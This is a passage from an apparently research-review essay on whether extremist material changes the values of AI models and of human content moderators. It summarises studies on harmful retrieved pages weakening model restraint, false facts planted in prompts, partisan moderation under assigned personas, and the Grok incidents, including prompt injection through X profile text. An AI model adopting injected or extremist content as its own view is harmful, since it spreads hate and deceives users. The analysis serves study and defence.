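A direct test could use the landlord's question again. One copy of a model would read the pamphlet accusing a minority of controlling the banks, another a rebuttal of it, and a third an article on plumbing. Each would then rank the same applicants for a flat. If models adopt values from their context, the pamphlet should lower the ranking of applicants from the minority and the rebuttal should not. If the subject alone triggers stereotypes, both texts might lower it. In either case, removing the text should restore the original ranking.

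Weakened restraint is by itself a problem for a company that runs a moderation tool. After reading a pamphlet, or even a rebuttal of one, the tool may be more willing to write a recruiting leaflet for the same movement. Screening the pages wouldn't reliably prevent this. A widely used safety classifier flagged only 39% of the pages that directly supported a harmful act and 19% of those that opposed it. When the classifier was given the request and the page together, it stopped 86% of the harmful pairs and none of the 488 harmless ones. But when the researchers replaced the harmful request with a neutral one to summarise the page, it stopped only 35%, so its decisions depended mainly on the request.

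### How an article's slant reaches the answer

Retrieved text can also shape what a model argues in reply to an ordinary question. Salari, Nunes Delfino and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, using about 1,100 academic articles on COVID-19 from 2020 to 2022. Some promoted treatments that health regulators had not approved, such as hydroxychloroquine. The researchers looked for words that tended to occur together, and a linguist interpreted the patterns as "discourses". One endorsed the disputed drugs, and another used seemingly rigorous statistics to argue that they saved lives.

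Four models answered questions with and without the articles. The researchers used cosine similarity, where 1 is the closest possible match, to measure how close the answers were to typical articles of each discourse. With the articles, average similarity in meaning rose from 0.80 to 0.87 for the discourse endorsing disputed drugs and from 0.80 to 0.88 for the statistical discourse. It stayed at 0.78 for a discourse about research ethics.

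This shows that a slant can pass from a source into an answer, but the instructions made that almost inevitable. When the models were given the articles, they were told to use only the retrieved text and ignore their own knowledge, so they were following instructions when their answers followed the articles. A similarity score also can't distinguish an endorsement from a neutral summary that uses the same terms.

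Instructions alone could reverse a model's answer. When asked about hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin with no articles to read, Gemini 2.0 Flash explained that trials had found no benefit. When the prompt described the favourable discourse and told the model to reflect it, but supplied no new evidence, it wrote that the combination had shown promise.

In *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, Salari, Amamou and colleagues (2026) repeated the work at five sampling temperatures, which control how randomly a model picks its words. The answers generally matched the articles least at the lowest temperature, though the differences were modest. In a separate test on GPT-4o mini, an instruction to stay neutral reduced the match in vocabulary more than the match in meaning, so part of the apparent neutrality may have been a change of wording. The researchers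 note that people may need to check whether similarity scores capture ideology.

When a source lacks information, a model may fill the gap with claims whose political slant doesn't come from the source. Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Hallucinations*, had four models answer questions about 21,727 American political news articles using only the article provided. Between 8% and 21% of the sentences in the answers had no support in the article or contradicted it. A classifier labelled 67.5% of these sentences left-leaning, and the figure was still 63.2% when the article came from the right.

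The models' inventions did not lean right after right-leaning articles, as we would expect if the models had simply absorbed each article's politics. This fits the leftward lean that other researchers have found in many models. But the classifier had to label every sentence left or right, and it was only moderately accurate (F1 of 0.74) on the articles it was designed for. If it tended to label short, neutral sentences as left-leaning, the figures would be much the same.

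### False facts in the prompt

A model that repeats a pamphlet's claim may be treating it as true or only reporting it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tested this by putting one false statement in the prompt, under the label "facts", and asking questions that depended on it. For example, if the statement gave the wrong founding year for a company, they might ask how old the company was.

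A model counted as believing the statement only if it used it without naming the prompt as its source. On one set of 80 false facts, the ordinary version of Qwen3-8B went along with the statement in 30% of its answers, but it did so without mentioning the source in only 8%. By this measure, the model usually didn't believe the statements it went along with. A method for reading words from the model's internal activity also found terms such as "false" and "wrong" well above their usual level.

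This is an encouraging result for models that read extremist material. A researcher would write "According to the pamphlet, the minority owns the banks," and a model that keeps the attribution has learned about the claim without adopting it.

Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model to drop the distinction by fine-tuning it on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by a prompt stating the fact. On simple questions about facts it hadn't seen in training, its belief rate rose from 9% to 65% after 100 training facts and to 86% after 10,000. It also began inventing supporting details, and the internal signs of falsehood mostly disappeared. A larger model with 27 billion parameters also learned to act on the facts, but it usually still named the prompt as its source.

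These beliefs were still weaker than beliefs trained in through documents about a single fact. In one test, the user asked whether the model was sure, then insisted that authoritative sources contradicted it. The model trained to accept facts from its prompt resisted this pressure better than an ordinary model, but not as well as a model trained on the particular falsehood. Beliefs in absurd claims and supposed recent events were especially weak. Penalising the model for mentioning the prompt made its answers look more convinced, but the researchers warn that this may have taught it to hide the source rather than believe the claim.

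The study is about facts, not values, and a statement the operator labels as fact carries more authority than a search result. But it shows that how readily a model adopts the claims it reads depends on its training. A developer who rewards a model for stating retrieved information confidently, without mentioning the source, might accidentally make it adopt those claims more readily.

### Moderation by a model with assigned politics

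An instruction can change a model's decisions as well as its arguments. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six models judge hateful content while playing invented people with strong political views. The researchers chose these people from the 200,000 described earlier, based on how each model answered the Political Compass Test while playing them.

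Overall accuracy hardly changed in most of the models. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, for example, it went from 80.8% without a role to 81.3% with one. But this average concealed a partisan pattern. The researchers also used 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups, all of which human annotators had labelled hateful. The largest model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, correctly flagged these shares:

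| Target of the hateful post | Model playing someone on the left | Model playing someone on the right | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wingers | 61% | 41% | 2.23 |
| Liberals | 70% | 51% | 2.19 |
| Right-wingers | 63% | 76% | 0.54 |
| Republicans | 56% | 68% | 0.59 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of flagging a post in the two roles:

odds ratio = [p_left / (1 − p_left)] / [p_right / (1 − p_right)]

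A value above 1 means the left-wing role flagged more posts. The 70-billion-parameter model and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen both protected whichever side they were playing. An 8-billion-parameter Llama flagged more posts of every kind when it played someone on the left. Civelli and colleagues think larger models are better at taking on an ideology, but their two largest models came from different families, so the effect of size is hard to isolate.

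Deciding which posts to flag is a choice, so these models met the fourth condition of the working standard while the role lasted, but they failed the third because a new role could reverse their preferences. An operator who tested only the models' overall accuracy would have missed the problem. Operators might never tell a moderation tool to be a partisan, but they could easily describe it as a concerned member of some community without checking how that changes its decisions about other groups.

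### Grok in July 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. In July 2025 it published a series of antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI attributed the messages to both extremist text in Grok's context and the instructions for handling that text.

According to an xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July accidentally added outdated instructions that changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was active for 16 hours. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that the old code made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. As a result, Grok gave "unethical or controversial opinions to engage the user", according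 to the company's account in ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts*. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that one of the instructions began "You tell it like it is".

People had been posting extremist messages on X long before 7 July, so the posts alone can't explain why Grok changed that night. The new instructions seem to explain the timing, and the posts probably supplied some of the content and tone. xAI hasn't published a test that separates the two effects, such as running the same instructions on harmless posts.

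An earlier incident suggests that instructions can strongly affect a model's answers even without harmful material from users. In May 2025, Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and later expressed doubt that the Nazis had killed six million Jews. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that the company attributed both to an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions.

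xAI also said that the cause in July was "independent of the underlying language model". That is true in the sense that nobody had retrained the model overnight. But a model's weights determine how readily it follows bad instructions or echoes a hateful post. In the experiments by Nawal and colleagues, the same kind of page had nearly nine times as much effect on one commercial model as on another. Musk's own complaint that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" is also partly a complaint about the model.

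xAI removed the instructions and wrote new ones. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*, xAI now instructed Grok to assume that the media and posts on X were biased and to trust its own "knowledge and values". It still encouraged politically incorrect statements if empirical evidence supported them. If changing the instructions was enough to stop the behaviour, the extremist posts hadn't given Grok lasting values. But Musk also unveiled a new version of the model, Grok 4, on 9 July, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the new instructions.

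Text from users caused trouble again in August 2026, when Grok made false accusations against Musk and called for his assassination, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). IBTimes UK traced the messages to the short biographies on users' X profiles. Grok itself blamed prompt injection, which means hiding instructions or claims in text that a model will read as part of its task. Grok's explanation is weak evidence, since a chatbot can invent a plausible account of its own errors. But the profile text is a simpler explanation than a sudden hatred of Musk, and it would affect Grok only while it was in Grok's context.

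Grok's replies also show how an effect of material in a model's context could become permanent. The replies are public posts on X, and xAI gained access to X's data for developing the chatbot when it bought the network in March 2025. If xAI trained a later model on posts from those 16 hours without removing Grok's own, that model would learn from extremist replies written in the assistant's voice.

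## What repeated exposure does to content moderators' beliefs

People who screen posts remember what they read, and some have come to believe it, whereas a model's weights do not change as it screens. *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (Newton, 2019), an article for the news site The Verge, draws on interviews with a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a contractor that reviewed Facebook posts in Phoenix, Arizona. One former moderator told Newton that he had begun to question parts of the history of the Holocaust. Another, whom Newton calls Randy, had seen so many videos about 9/11 that he no longer believed it was a terrorist attack.

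One auditor tried to convince co-workers that the Earth is flat. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, the moderators were horrified at first, but as they saw more conspiracy posts, some began to suspect that a survivor they had seen on CNN was too old to be a pupil. A former moderator remembered telling them that this was "the crazy stuff we're supposed to be moderating".

Kate Starbird, who led a team studying online disinformation at the University of Washington, said that people on the team had also started to believe some of the theories they were reading about (Owen 2019, Nieman Lab). Like the historian of fascism in the opening example, they were reading the material to study it.

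### What the testimony can establish

If these accounts are honest, people who review conspiracy theories for a living can come to believe them, but it is unclear how often this happens. In PBS's *Facebook moderators battle hate speech and violence*, Newton said that "a lot of the moderators" interviewed now believed some of the theories. The dozen people interviewed were a small share of the roughly 1,000 who worked at the site, and those with a disturbing story may have been more willing to talk. Facebook told Newton that the stories didn't reflect most contractors' daily experience.

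There is also no baseline for how many moderators held such beliefs before they started the job. Bowes and Fazio (2026) point out in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* that most Americans endorse at least one conspiracy theory. If 3% of adults in Phoenix (an invented figure) already doubted the official account of 9/11, a site with 1,000 workers would employ about 30 doubters before any of them had reviewed a post. Randy's account is better evidence than a head count because he described a change in his own beliefs, though people can misremember when they started to believe something.

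Even if the job changed Randy's beliefs, the posts may not have been the only cause. The flat-Earth auditor was trying to win others over, so colleagues may have spread some beliefs. Quartz's *Facebook content moderators end up believing conspiracy theories spread on the platform* quotes an argument that conspiracy theories thrive on anxiety and uncertainty, and moderators experience a lot of both. Randy had post-traumatic stress disorder and slept with a gun beside him. In a radio interview carried by HPPR, Newton said that training taught moderators to decide whether a post should stay up, but not how to resist fringe ideas.

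In The Guardian's *Revealed* (2019), moderators in Berlin said that the hate speech and fake news they read every day had pushed some of their colleagues towards the far right. This is the testimony that comes closest to describing a change of ideology, but it is second-hand.

### An experiment with working moderators

*Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with employees of TaskUs, a company that moderates content for major technology firms. The researchers isolated the effect of exposure by randomly choosing which claims each person saw first. The illusory truth effect is people's tendency to find a claim more believable if they have encountered it before. Psychologists had studied it for decades, but apparently never in professional moderators.

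The 199 moderators in the first experiment worked mostly in India and the Philippines and took part during their shifts. Each saw 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them true, and rated how interesting they were. After some questionnaires, they rated the accuracy of 48 headlines from 1 to 6. These were the original 16 and 32 new ones, again half true and half false.

The moderators judged 48.5% of the repeated headlines true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones, a difference of 3.2 percentage points, or 7.1% in relative terms. This means each moderator believed, on average, about half a headline more out of 16. The paper's abstract calls the 7.1% an increase in belief in false claims, but the figure covers both true and false headlines.

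The statistical model separates the two kinds:

rating = c + 0.66 · V + 0.10 · R − 0.03 · V · R

Here c is a constant. V is ½ for a true headline and −½ for a false one, and R is ½ for a repeated headline and −½ for a new one. Repetition therefore raised the rating of a false headline by 0.115 points and that of a true one by 0.085, and the difference between these two effects is small enough to be chance. The moderators could still tell true from false to some extent, since they rated true headlines 0.66 points higher than false ones, over six times the effect of repetition.

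The effect was small, at a tenth of a point, but it came from seeing each headline only once, a short time earlier. It occurred even though everyone had worked at the company for at least three months.

### Judging accuracy first

Lin and colleagues had thought the job might protect moderators, because people who assess content all day might habitually ask whether it is true. Earlier studies had found that judging a claim's accuracy when first seeing it weakens the illusory truth effect. The researchers therefore ran further experiments in which a randomly chosen half of the participants first rated the headlines for accuracy instead of interest.

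The researchers first tested members of the public in India and the Philippines, then repeated the test with 239 other moderators at TaskUs. The table shows how many points higher people rated repeated false headlines than new false ones on the six-point scale.

| Participants | Number | Rated interest first | Rated accuracy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian public | 997 | +0.11 | −0.03 |
| Philippine public | 1,184 | +0.12 | −0.05 |
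| Moderators | 239 | +0.09 | about −0.06 |

Rating accuracy first removed the effect of repetition in all three groups. The evidence is weakest for the moderators because there were fewer of them. Their estimated benefit was 0.15 points, with a plausible range of 0.02 to 0.28. Another 50 moderators dropped out, and the survey software didn't record which group they were in. When the researchers combined true and false headlines for the moderators who had rated interest, the effect of repetition was only 0.06, and its interval included zero.

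These experiments also differ from real moderation in that moderators don't usually rate posts for interest. Some of their decisions require them to judge truth, such as when a rule bans false medical claims, but others don't. Newton reports that Facebook set its contractors a 95% target for "accuracy", meaning how often auditors agreed with a moderator's decision. One moderator complained that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious heroin sale, the decision counted as correct. A moderator could therefore score well without asking whether a post was true.

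The headlines were about COVID-19, so the results may not apply to claims about a minority or a massacre. Four of the eight authors worked for TaskUs and one for Google, and companies that employ moderators have an interest in evidence that a cheap remedy works. But the researchers also found that moderators are susceptible, which suits those companies less, and they registered their plans in advance and published their data.

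### How large the effect is and what changes it

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They expressed the effect as Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average rating of repeated claims − average rating of new claims) / standard deviation of the ratings

Correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects gave an effect size (g) of 0.37. If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated claim picked at random would get a higher rating than a new one about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The effect was much smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for ordinary statements such as trivia (0.41), perhaps because people read headlines more warily.

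What happened when people first met a claim made a large difference:

| At first exposure | Effect of repetition (g) |
|---|---|
| People only read or listened | 0.47 |
| People did an unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 |
| People judged whether the claim was true | 0.10 |
| No general warning | 0.44 |
| General warning that some claims were false | 0.34 |
| No cue about the particular claim | 0.43 |
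| Cue that the particular claim was true | 0.70 |
| Cue that the particular claim was false | −0.18 |

The studies behind these averages also differed in other ways. Once Ye and colleagues adjusted for those differences, general warnings had no significant effect. Cues that a particular claim was false still had an effect, and on average they reversed the illusion, so people believed repeated claims less than new ones. These cues worked better on people than disclaimers identifying the false parts of training documents worked on models.

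The kind of cue seems to matter. Telling people afterwards which claims were false worked well, as did attributing the claims to an unreliable source or adding a phrase such as "it is unlikely that". A plain label such as "false" had no reliable effect. Each of these findings rests on between 2 and 16 results, so the ranking could easily change, but it gives little reason to think that a software flag protects a moderator from believing a claim.

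Two other points limit how far the meta-analysis applies to moderators. The protection from judging a claim's truth seems to fade after about two days. Lin and colleagues suggest asking moderators to judge accuracy from time to time, which might renew the protection, but they tested people only within a single session. Ye and colleagues also left out studies in which people saw a claim several times before rating it, as moderators normally do during a viral hoax.

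### Why repetition makes a claim feel true

The main explanation is processing fluency, the feeling of ease or difficulty that comes with a mental task. A claim is easier to process the second time. In everyday life, true claims tend to be easier to process than false ones, partly because people meet them more often, so people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth. This misleads them when a claim feels easy only because they have seen it before.

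Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, cite evidence for this account from studies without repetition. People find statements more believable in a font that is easy to read or an accent that is easy to follow. Ye and colleagues cite a more direct test, in which people who had learned to associate ease with falsehood found repeated claims less believable. In a related theory, repetition strengthens the links between a claim's parts in memory, such as "minority" and "banks". The two theories are compatible because stronger links would also make the claim easier to process.

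Fluency might suggest that a moderator who sees the same claim hundreds of times will become certain of it. Hassan and Barber tested this on a smaller scale by showing people obscure but true facts up to 27 times. A week later, 57 people rated the facts on a six-point scale. New facts averaged 3.64, facts they had seen once 4.26, and facts they had seen 27 times 4.87. The first exposure therefore added as much belief as the next 26 put together. Hassan and Barber describe the pattern as logarithmic:

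rating ≈ a + b · log(1 + n)

Here n is the number of earlier exposures, and a and b are constants. Under this formula, going from one exposure to three raises belief as much as going from 49 to 99. Belief showed no statistically significant increase beyond nine exposures.

This is partly reassuring, because a moderator's hundredth encounter with a hoax should add little to the effect of the first few. It also means training and prompts would have to come early. But the experiment used trivia that nobody had a motive to spread. Hassan and Barber describe another study, in which a newspaper interview repeated the claim that small loans reduce poverty. Readers who saw the claim more often also became more suspicious that someone was trying to persuade them, which reduced their belief in it. Crude propaganda may provoke the same suspicion in moderators.

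### From believing a claim to adopting an ideology

Bowes and Fazio studied material closer to an extremist pamphlet. They had 296 Americans rate 36 conspiracy theories, such as the claim that a few Wall Street bankers secretly planned the 2007–2008 financial crisis, and 36 false trivia statements that other people had found equally plausible. Seeing a statement once before raised its average rating from 2.83 to 2.91 out of 6 for conspiracy theories and from 2.80 to 2.95 for trivia. The two increases didn't differ significantly in the main analysis, but the study was too small to rule out a modest difference.

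Ratings of the conspiracy theories stayed on the "false" side of the scale even after repetition. An increase of 0.08 points is much smaller than Randy's change in belief, so if the posts did change his mind, fluency was probably only part of the reason. He may also have found the videos' arguments convincing, or trusted colleagues who did.

All these experiments measure belief in particular claims, which is only one of the four outcomes that can follow from exposure. No participant had to rank applicants for a flat or say whether the state should expel a minority. Bowes and Fazio note that it is unknown whether the increased belief lasts, spreads to other conspiracy theories or changes what people do. These are three of the four conditions in the working standard for value adoption.

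In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025) measured political attitudes in members of the public rather than moderators. They asked 2,622 people in Germany and the United States to judge eight invented social media posts each, many of them hateful, and decide what should happen to the posts and the people who wrote them. Half answered questions about their own views before judging the posts and half afterwards. Judging the posts didn't increase support for a slogan demanding that Muslims leave the country. In Germany, support for the slogan was 5 percentage points lower among those who answered afterwards. Across both countries, support for letting people express deeply offensive opinions was 8 points lower in that group.

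Acting as a moderator for a few minutes therefore seems to have made people less tolerant of hateful views, at least in their survey answers. The task may also have reminded participants that such views are unacceptable, in which case some may have hidden their opinions rather than changed them.

Other research on hate speech is less encouraging. *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 55 studies and found that exposure worsened people's attitudes towards the targeted groups. The average effect in experiments was moderate (0.41 standard deviations), but the estimate was uncertain and the true effect could be close to zero. Exposure didn't increase support for hateful content or political violence. There were too few studies of political beliefs to combine, and the reviewers conclude that very little is known about how exposure affects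 extremist views.

Judging hate speech may protect people in a way that merely seeing it doesn't, which would explain why the two results differ. That would be an example of instrumental exposure. But the studies differ in many other ways, and Munzert and colleagues had no comparison group that read the same posts without judging them.

A search of PubMed, an index of biomedical research, found no study that followed professional moderators' political or moral attitudes over time. One may exist in a social science journal that PubMed doesn't cover. Without such a study, the evidence that the job changes anyone's ideology is mostly testimony, some of it second-hand.

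A company like TaskUs could fairly easily run an experiment on how extremist posts affect moderators' beliefs. It could survey recruits before their first shift, randomly assign them to review either extremist posts or spam, and survey them again after six months and after they leave. The survey should ask about claims the moderators have reviewed and claims they haven't, and should also ask them to make decisions, such as which of several applicants deserves a flat. Random assignment would show how much of any change came from the extremist posts, since both groups would have the same employer, similar pay and many of the same colleagues.

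## Distress, desensitisation and radicalisation in people who handle extremist content

Extremism researchers read much of the same material as content moderators, but they choose to read it and can usually stop. Many study a movement's propaganda for years. If repeated contact were enough to make people adopt extremist values, some of these researchers should have adopted them. The harm they report is mostly distress, though few studies have included questions about their politics.

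### What extremism researchers report

The most detailed account comes from the REASSURE project on the welfare of people who study extremism online. *Online Extremism and Terrorism Researchers' Security, Safety, and Resilience* (Pearson, Whittaker and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 39 researchers at universities, think tanks and similar institutes in nine Western countries. About three-quarters had studied violent jihadism, a similar share had studied the far right, and some had studied both. Two-thirds were doctoral students or early in their careers.

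Twelve of the 39 interviewees reported no harm from the work. The other 27 reported some, and 22 of them described it as significant. Nine had received death threats, but the most common harm was psychological. Some had intrusive memories of a particular execution video. One was so absorbed in Islamic State magazines that when a colleague mentioned a student who hadn't submitted an assignment, she misheard and thought the student had died.

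None of the interviewees described being drawn towards an ideology they studied. Some instead described becoming more suspicious or cynical. A doctoral student working on misogynist extremism began to wonder whether each man she passed on campus belonged to the movement. Another, who studied far-right videos about the extinction of white people, found them "soul-destroying" and felt increasingly cynical. The closest thing to attachment was one researcher's grief for people he knew. He had exchanged messages with more than 50 jihadist fighters and was upset when some he had known for over two years were killed.

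The interviews are weak evidence that nobody was converted. The standard questions covered risks, well-being and coping, but not whether the researchers' own political views had changed. The interviewers worked in the same small field, so admitting sympathy for a terrorist group to them could have ended a researcher's career. They found participants through their own contacts and would probably have missed anyone who had converted and left the field. Even if they had asked all 39 researchers directly and received honest answers, finding no converts would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

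Most interviewees had little formal preparation. Nineteen wished they had known more about the material and its possible effects before they started. Twenty turned to colleagues first when they needed help. Eleven thought their institutions' counsellors were too general for this kind of work, and one doctoral student distressed his counsellor by describing a video. Colleagues could also make things worse. Eight interviewees described a macho culture around violent videos, and one remembered watching them as "a badge of honour".

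Later publications add fewer new interviewees than it might seem. Whittaker, Pearson and colleagues, in *Catch 22* (2025), reanalysed the same 39 interviews to study how ethics committees treat researchers' welfare. VOX-Pol, a research network on online extremism, also published a report based on 21 interviews with people who study the far right and the "manosphere", a group of largely misogynist online communities.

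A larger survey, *Understanding the Trauma-Related Effects of Terrorist Propaganda on Researchers* (Lakomy and Bożek, 2023), found similar distress among 95 published terrorism researchers. About 14% said that terrorist propaganda always or often traumatised them, 42% said sometimes, 24% rarely and 20% never. More than half had lost hope for the future at least once, and a similar share had at some point been unable to trust others. Employers had given 83% of them no training or support for this work.

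About 77% of the researchers in this survey agreed that scenes of death could traumatise a researcher in the long run, while 49% agreed that religious or ideological indoctrination could. Trauma is a different risk from persuasion, since a calm, well-argued pamphlet might change a reader's mind without causing any distress.

### Distress among content moderators

Moderators have less control over what they see. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry. More than three-quarters had seen hate speech at work, and about a third had seen child sexual abuse material.

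The researchers measured distress with the CORE-10, ten questions about the past week that cover anxiety, depression, trauma and similar problems. Each answer scores from 0 to 4, for a maximum of 40. A separate questionnaire measured well-being. The table compares the results with earlier results from Spence and colleagues, who recruited moderators through an anonymous online survey.

| Result | Earlier research | 2025 survey |
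|---|---|---|
| Moderate to severe distress | 34.6% | 24.4% |
| Distress score of 13 or more, a level associated with clinical depression | 47.6% | 33.8% |
| Low well-being | 27.4% | 28.8% |

The lower distress in the newer survey may be partly due to who took part. Moderators with a bad experience may have been keener to answer the earlier survey, which was open and online, whereas about 80% of the company's moderators answered the newer one. Participants in the newer survey were also younger and mostly based in Asia, and they had spent less time in the job.

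Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored 4.5 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less than monthly. Spence and DeMarco call this a dose–response effect: more exposure goes with more distress. But the two less exposed groups differed by only about 0.2 points, so nearly all of the difference is between daily and less frequent exposure.

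The direction of causation is also uncertain, because the survey asked how often moderators saw content that *they found* distressing. Someone who is already depressed may find more posts distressing, which would produce the same pattern even if everyone saw the same posts.

The survey also measured secondary trauma, meaning trauma-like symptoms from exposure to other people's suffering. Moderators rated 17 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including one that most people aren't trustworthy. The average rating was about 2.6, slightly towards disagreement. Moderators with daily exposure again scored higher.

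Moderators who dealt with problems directly, for instance by planning what to do, had less distress and secondary trauma than those who relied on denial or other forms of avoidance. Moderators who used the company's well-being services had less secondary trauma than those who didn't, but no clear difference in general distress. Those who worried about the confidentiality of the services were more distressed. These are correlations too, and people who feel well may find it easier to make plans and trust a counsellor.

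The survey's main gap is that nobody measured these moderators before they took the job. It also left out those who had already quit. The only hint of a comparison comes from 89 moderators who had moved from customer support, half of whom said the move had improved their well-being. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (2025) followed moderators in a resilience programme for 18 months, which is a better way to detect change. But it measured psychological outcomes, so it doesn't show whether their political views changed.

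Distress could affect someone's politics. *A model for secondary traumatic stress following workplace exposure to traumatic material* (Woodhams and Duran, 2024) builds on Ehlers and Clark's model of post-traumatic stress, in which the disorder persists because a past event still feels like a present threat. A moderator who watches jihadist executions and feels constantly threatened seems unlikely to become a jihadist, but might come to fear Muslims in general. A study that measured only sympathy for the videos' makers would miss this change, even though it could lead the moderator towards anti-Muslim extremism.

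### What happens when the material stops shocking people

Desensitisation means a weaker emotional response after repeated exposure. Fourteen of the 39 REASSURE interviewees said the material no longer affected them. One senior academic checked a video before putting it in a final exam, but the beheading in it didn't register with her. A doctoral student remembered more experienced colleagues joking about "grabbing the popcorn" before an execution video, and hoped never to become like them.

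Some interviewees considered this numbness necessary for the job, and it may explain why experienced researchers reported less harm. Of the 13 with five or fewer years in the field, 12 had experienced harm that affected them, while five of the ten with at least ten years reported no significant harm. Cannon (2023), in *Can't Stand the Heat?*, suggests that senior researchers may either understand the risks better or have become desensitised. Lakomy and Bożek's survey somewhat supports the first explanation. Among researchers who had viewed more than 10,000 pieces of propaganda, 96% agreed that long-term exposure can harm a researcher's mood, compared with 62% of those who had viewed no more than 1,000.

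A third explanation is that the people who suffered most had already left. *Vicarious Trauma via the Observation of Extremist Atrocities* (2025), a review of research on occupations from drone warfare to digital forensics, found that people exposed to traumatic material were more likely to want to leave their jobs. If the most distressed researchers did leave, the senior researchers who remained would look resilient even if nobody had become tougher.

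Lakomy and Bożek also ran an experiment with an eye-tracker and a device that measured skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal. Terrorism researchers watching terrorist propaganda showed more emotional instability than other researchers watching ordinary internet content. But both the people and the material differed between the groups, so the experiment can't show whether years of exposure had dulled anyone's reactions. Testing that would require showing newcomers the same propaganda, which Lakomy and Bożek decided against because of the risk of trauma.

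People can become numb to gore without agreeing with those who filmed it. Hate speech may be different, because taking offence at an insult may help keep people from accepting it. Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski (2018) proposed a similar link. According to *Online interventions for reducing hate speech and cyberhate*, their research suggests that exposure makes prejudiced attitudes seem normal, which then increases bias against the targeted groups.

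A brain-imaging experiment supports the idea of numbing but not necessarily the link to prejudice. In *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms* (2023), researchers exposed people to hate speech for about a quarter of an hour and then had them follow stories about someone in pain. Exposure reduced activity in a brain region involved in thinking about other people's minds, whether the person in pain was Polish or Arab. If the hate speech had mainly increased prejudice, one would expect a larger drop for one group than for the other. A general loss of empathy isn't the same as adopting an ideology. The experiment also measured brain activity rather than how people treat others.

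The review by Madriaza and colleagues provides broader evidence that hate speech worsens attitudes. It included 22 randomised experiments and 25 correlational studies, and found a moderate but uncertain average effect in the experiments. The link to prejudice therefore doesn't depend on one team's work, though the role of desensitisation in it is less certain.

Judging hate speech may have the opposite effect to mere exposure. In an experiment by Munzert and colleagues, participants became less tolerant of offensive opinions after briefly acting as moderators, as the researchers had predicted beforehand. But according to Spence and DeMarco, professional moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds for a decision and may make thousands in a shift. A habit of careful judgement could easily wear off at that pace, and desensitisation would have much more time to develop than in a brief experiment.

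### Media exposure and radicalisation

*What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?* (Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd, 2022) reviews 4 experimental and 49 observational studies, mostly of people in Europe and North America. It distinguishes radical attitudes, meaning support for violence for a cause or willingness to use it, from involvement in such violence.

In the experiments, a single exposure to material expected to radicalise people had an effect of g = 0.08 on their attitudes (plausible range −0.03 to 0.19). A randomly chosen person who saw the material would be more radical than one who didn't about 52% of the time, barely more than chance. The effect was slightly larger among people with aggressive personalities (g = 0.13).

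The observational studies found stronger relationships, which the review expressed as correlations (*r*) from −1 to 1.

| Type of media use | Correlation with radical attitudes | Correlation with involvement in violence |
|---|---|---|
| Watching television | 0.01 | – |
| Passive exposure to radical content online | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Active exposure to radical content online | 0.22 | 0.28 |

Passive exposure requires no participation, so a researcher who only reads a forum would be passively exposed. Active exposure can include posting or talking to other users. The estimates for the two are too close to establish that either has a stronger relationship with radicalisation. A correlation of 0.24 means that two measures share about 6% of their variation, which is the square of the correlation.

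These correlations don't show that the content radicalised anyone. People who already support a movement are more likely to look for its videos, and most of the studies couldn't establish which came first. Young men with poor self-control might also be more likely both to see such material and to support violence. Wolfowicz and colleagues judged most of the studies to be of low quality. Experiments are better suited to identifying causes, but these ones tested a single exposure, so they are weak evidence about people who see such material thousands of times at work.

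Studying moderators could help separate these explanations because software or a manager often decides which posts they see. If the correlation exists mainly because sympathisers look for radical content, it should largely disappear among people who see that content only because their employer assigned it. If the content itself radicalises people, moderators assigned more of it should become more radical.

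Researchers would need to measure the work's influence on moderators over time instead of asking them whether it had influenced them. Wolfowicz and colleagues describe interviews with dozens of imprisoned terrorism offenders who believed that the media had little effect on their own views but a significant effect on other people's, which psychologists call the third-person effect. One REASSURE interviewee, who had studied online jihadism for almost 20 years, said that the material had never knowingly affected him in any major way. He may well be right, but the offenders also believed that the media had little effect on them.

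### Protected by the job or unlikely to convert

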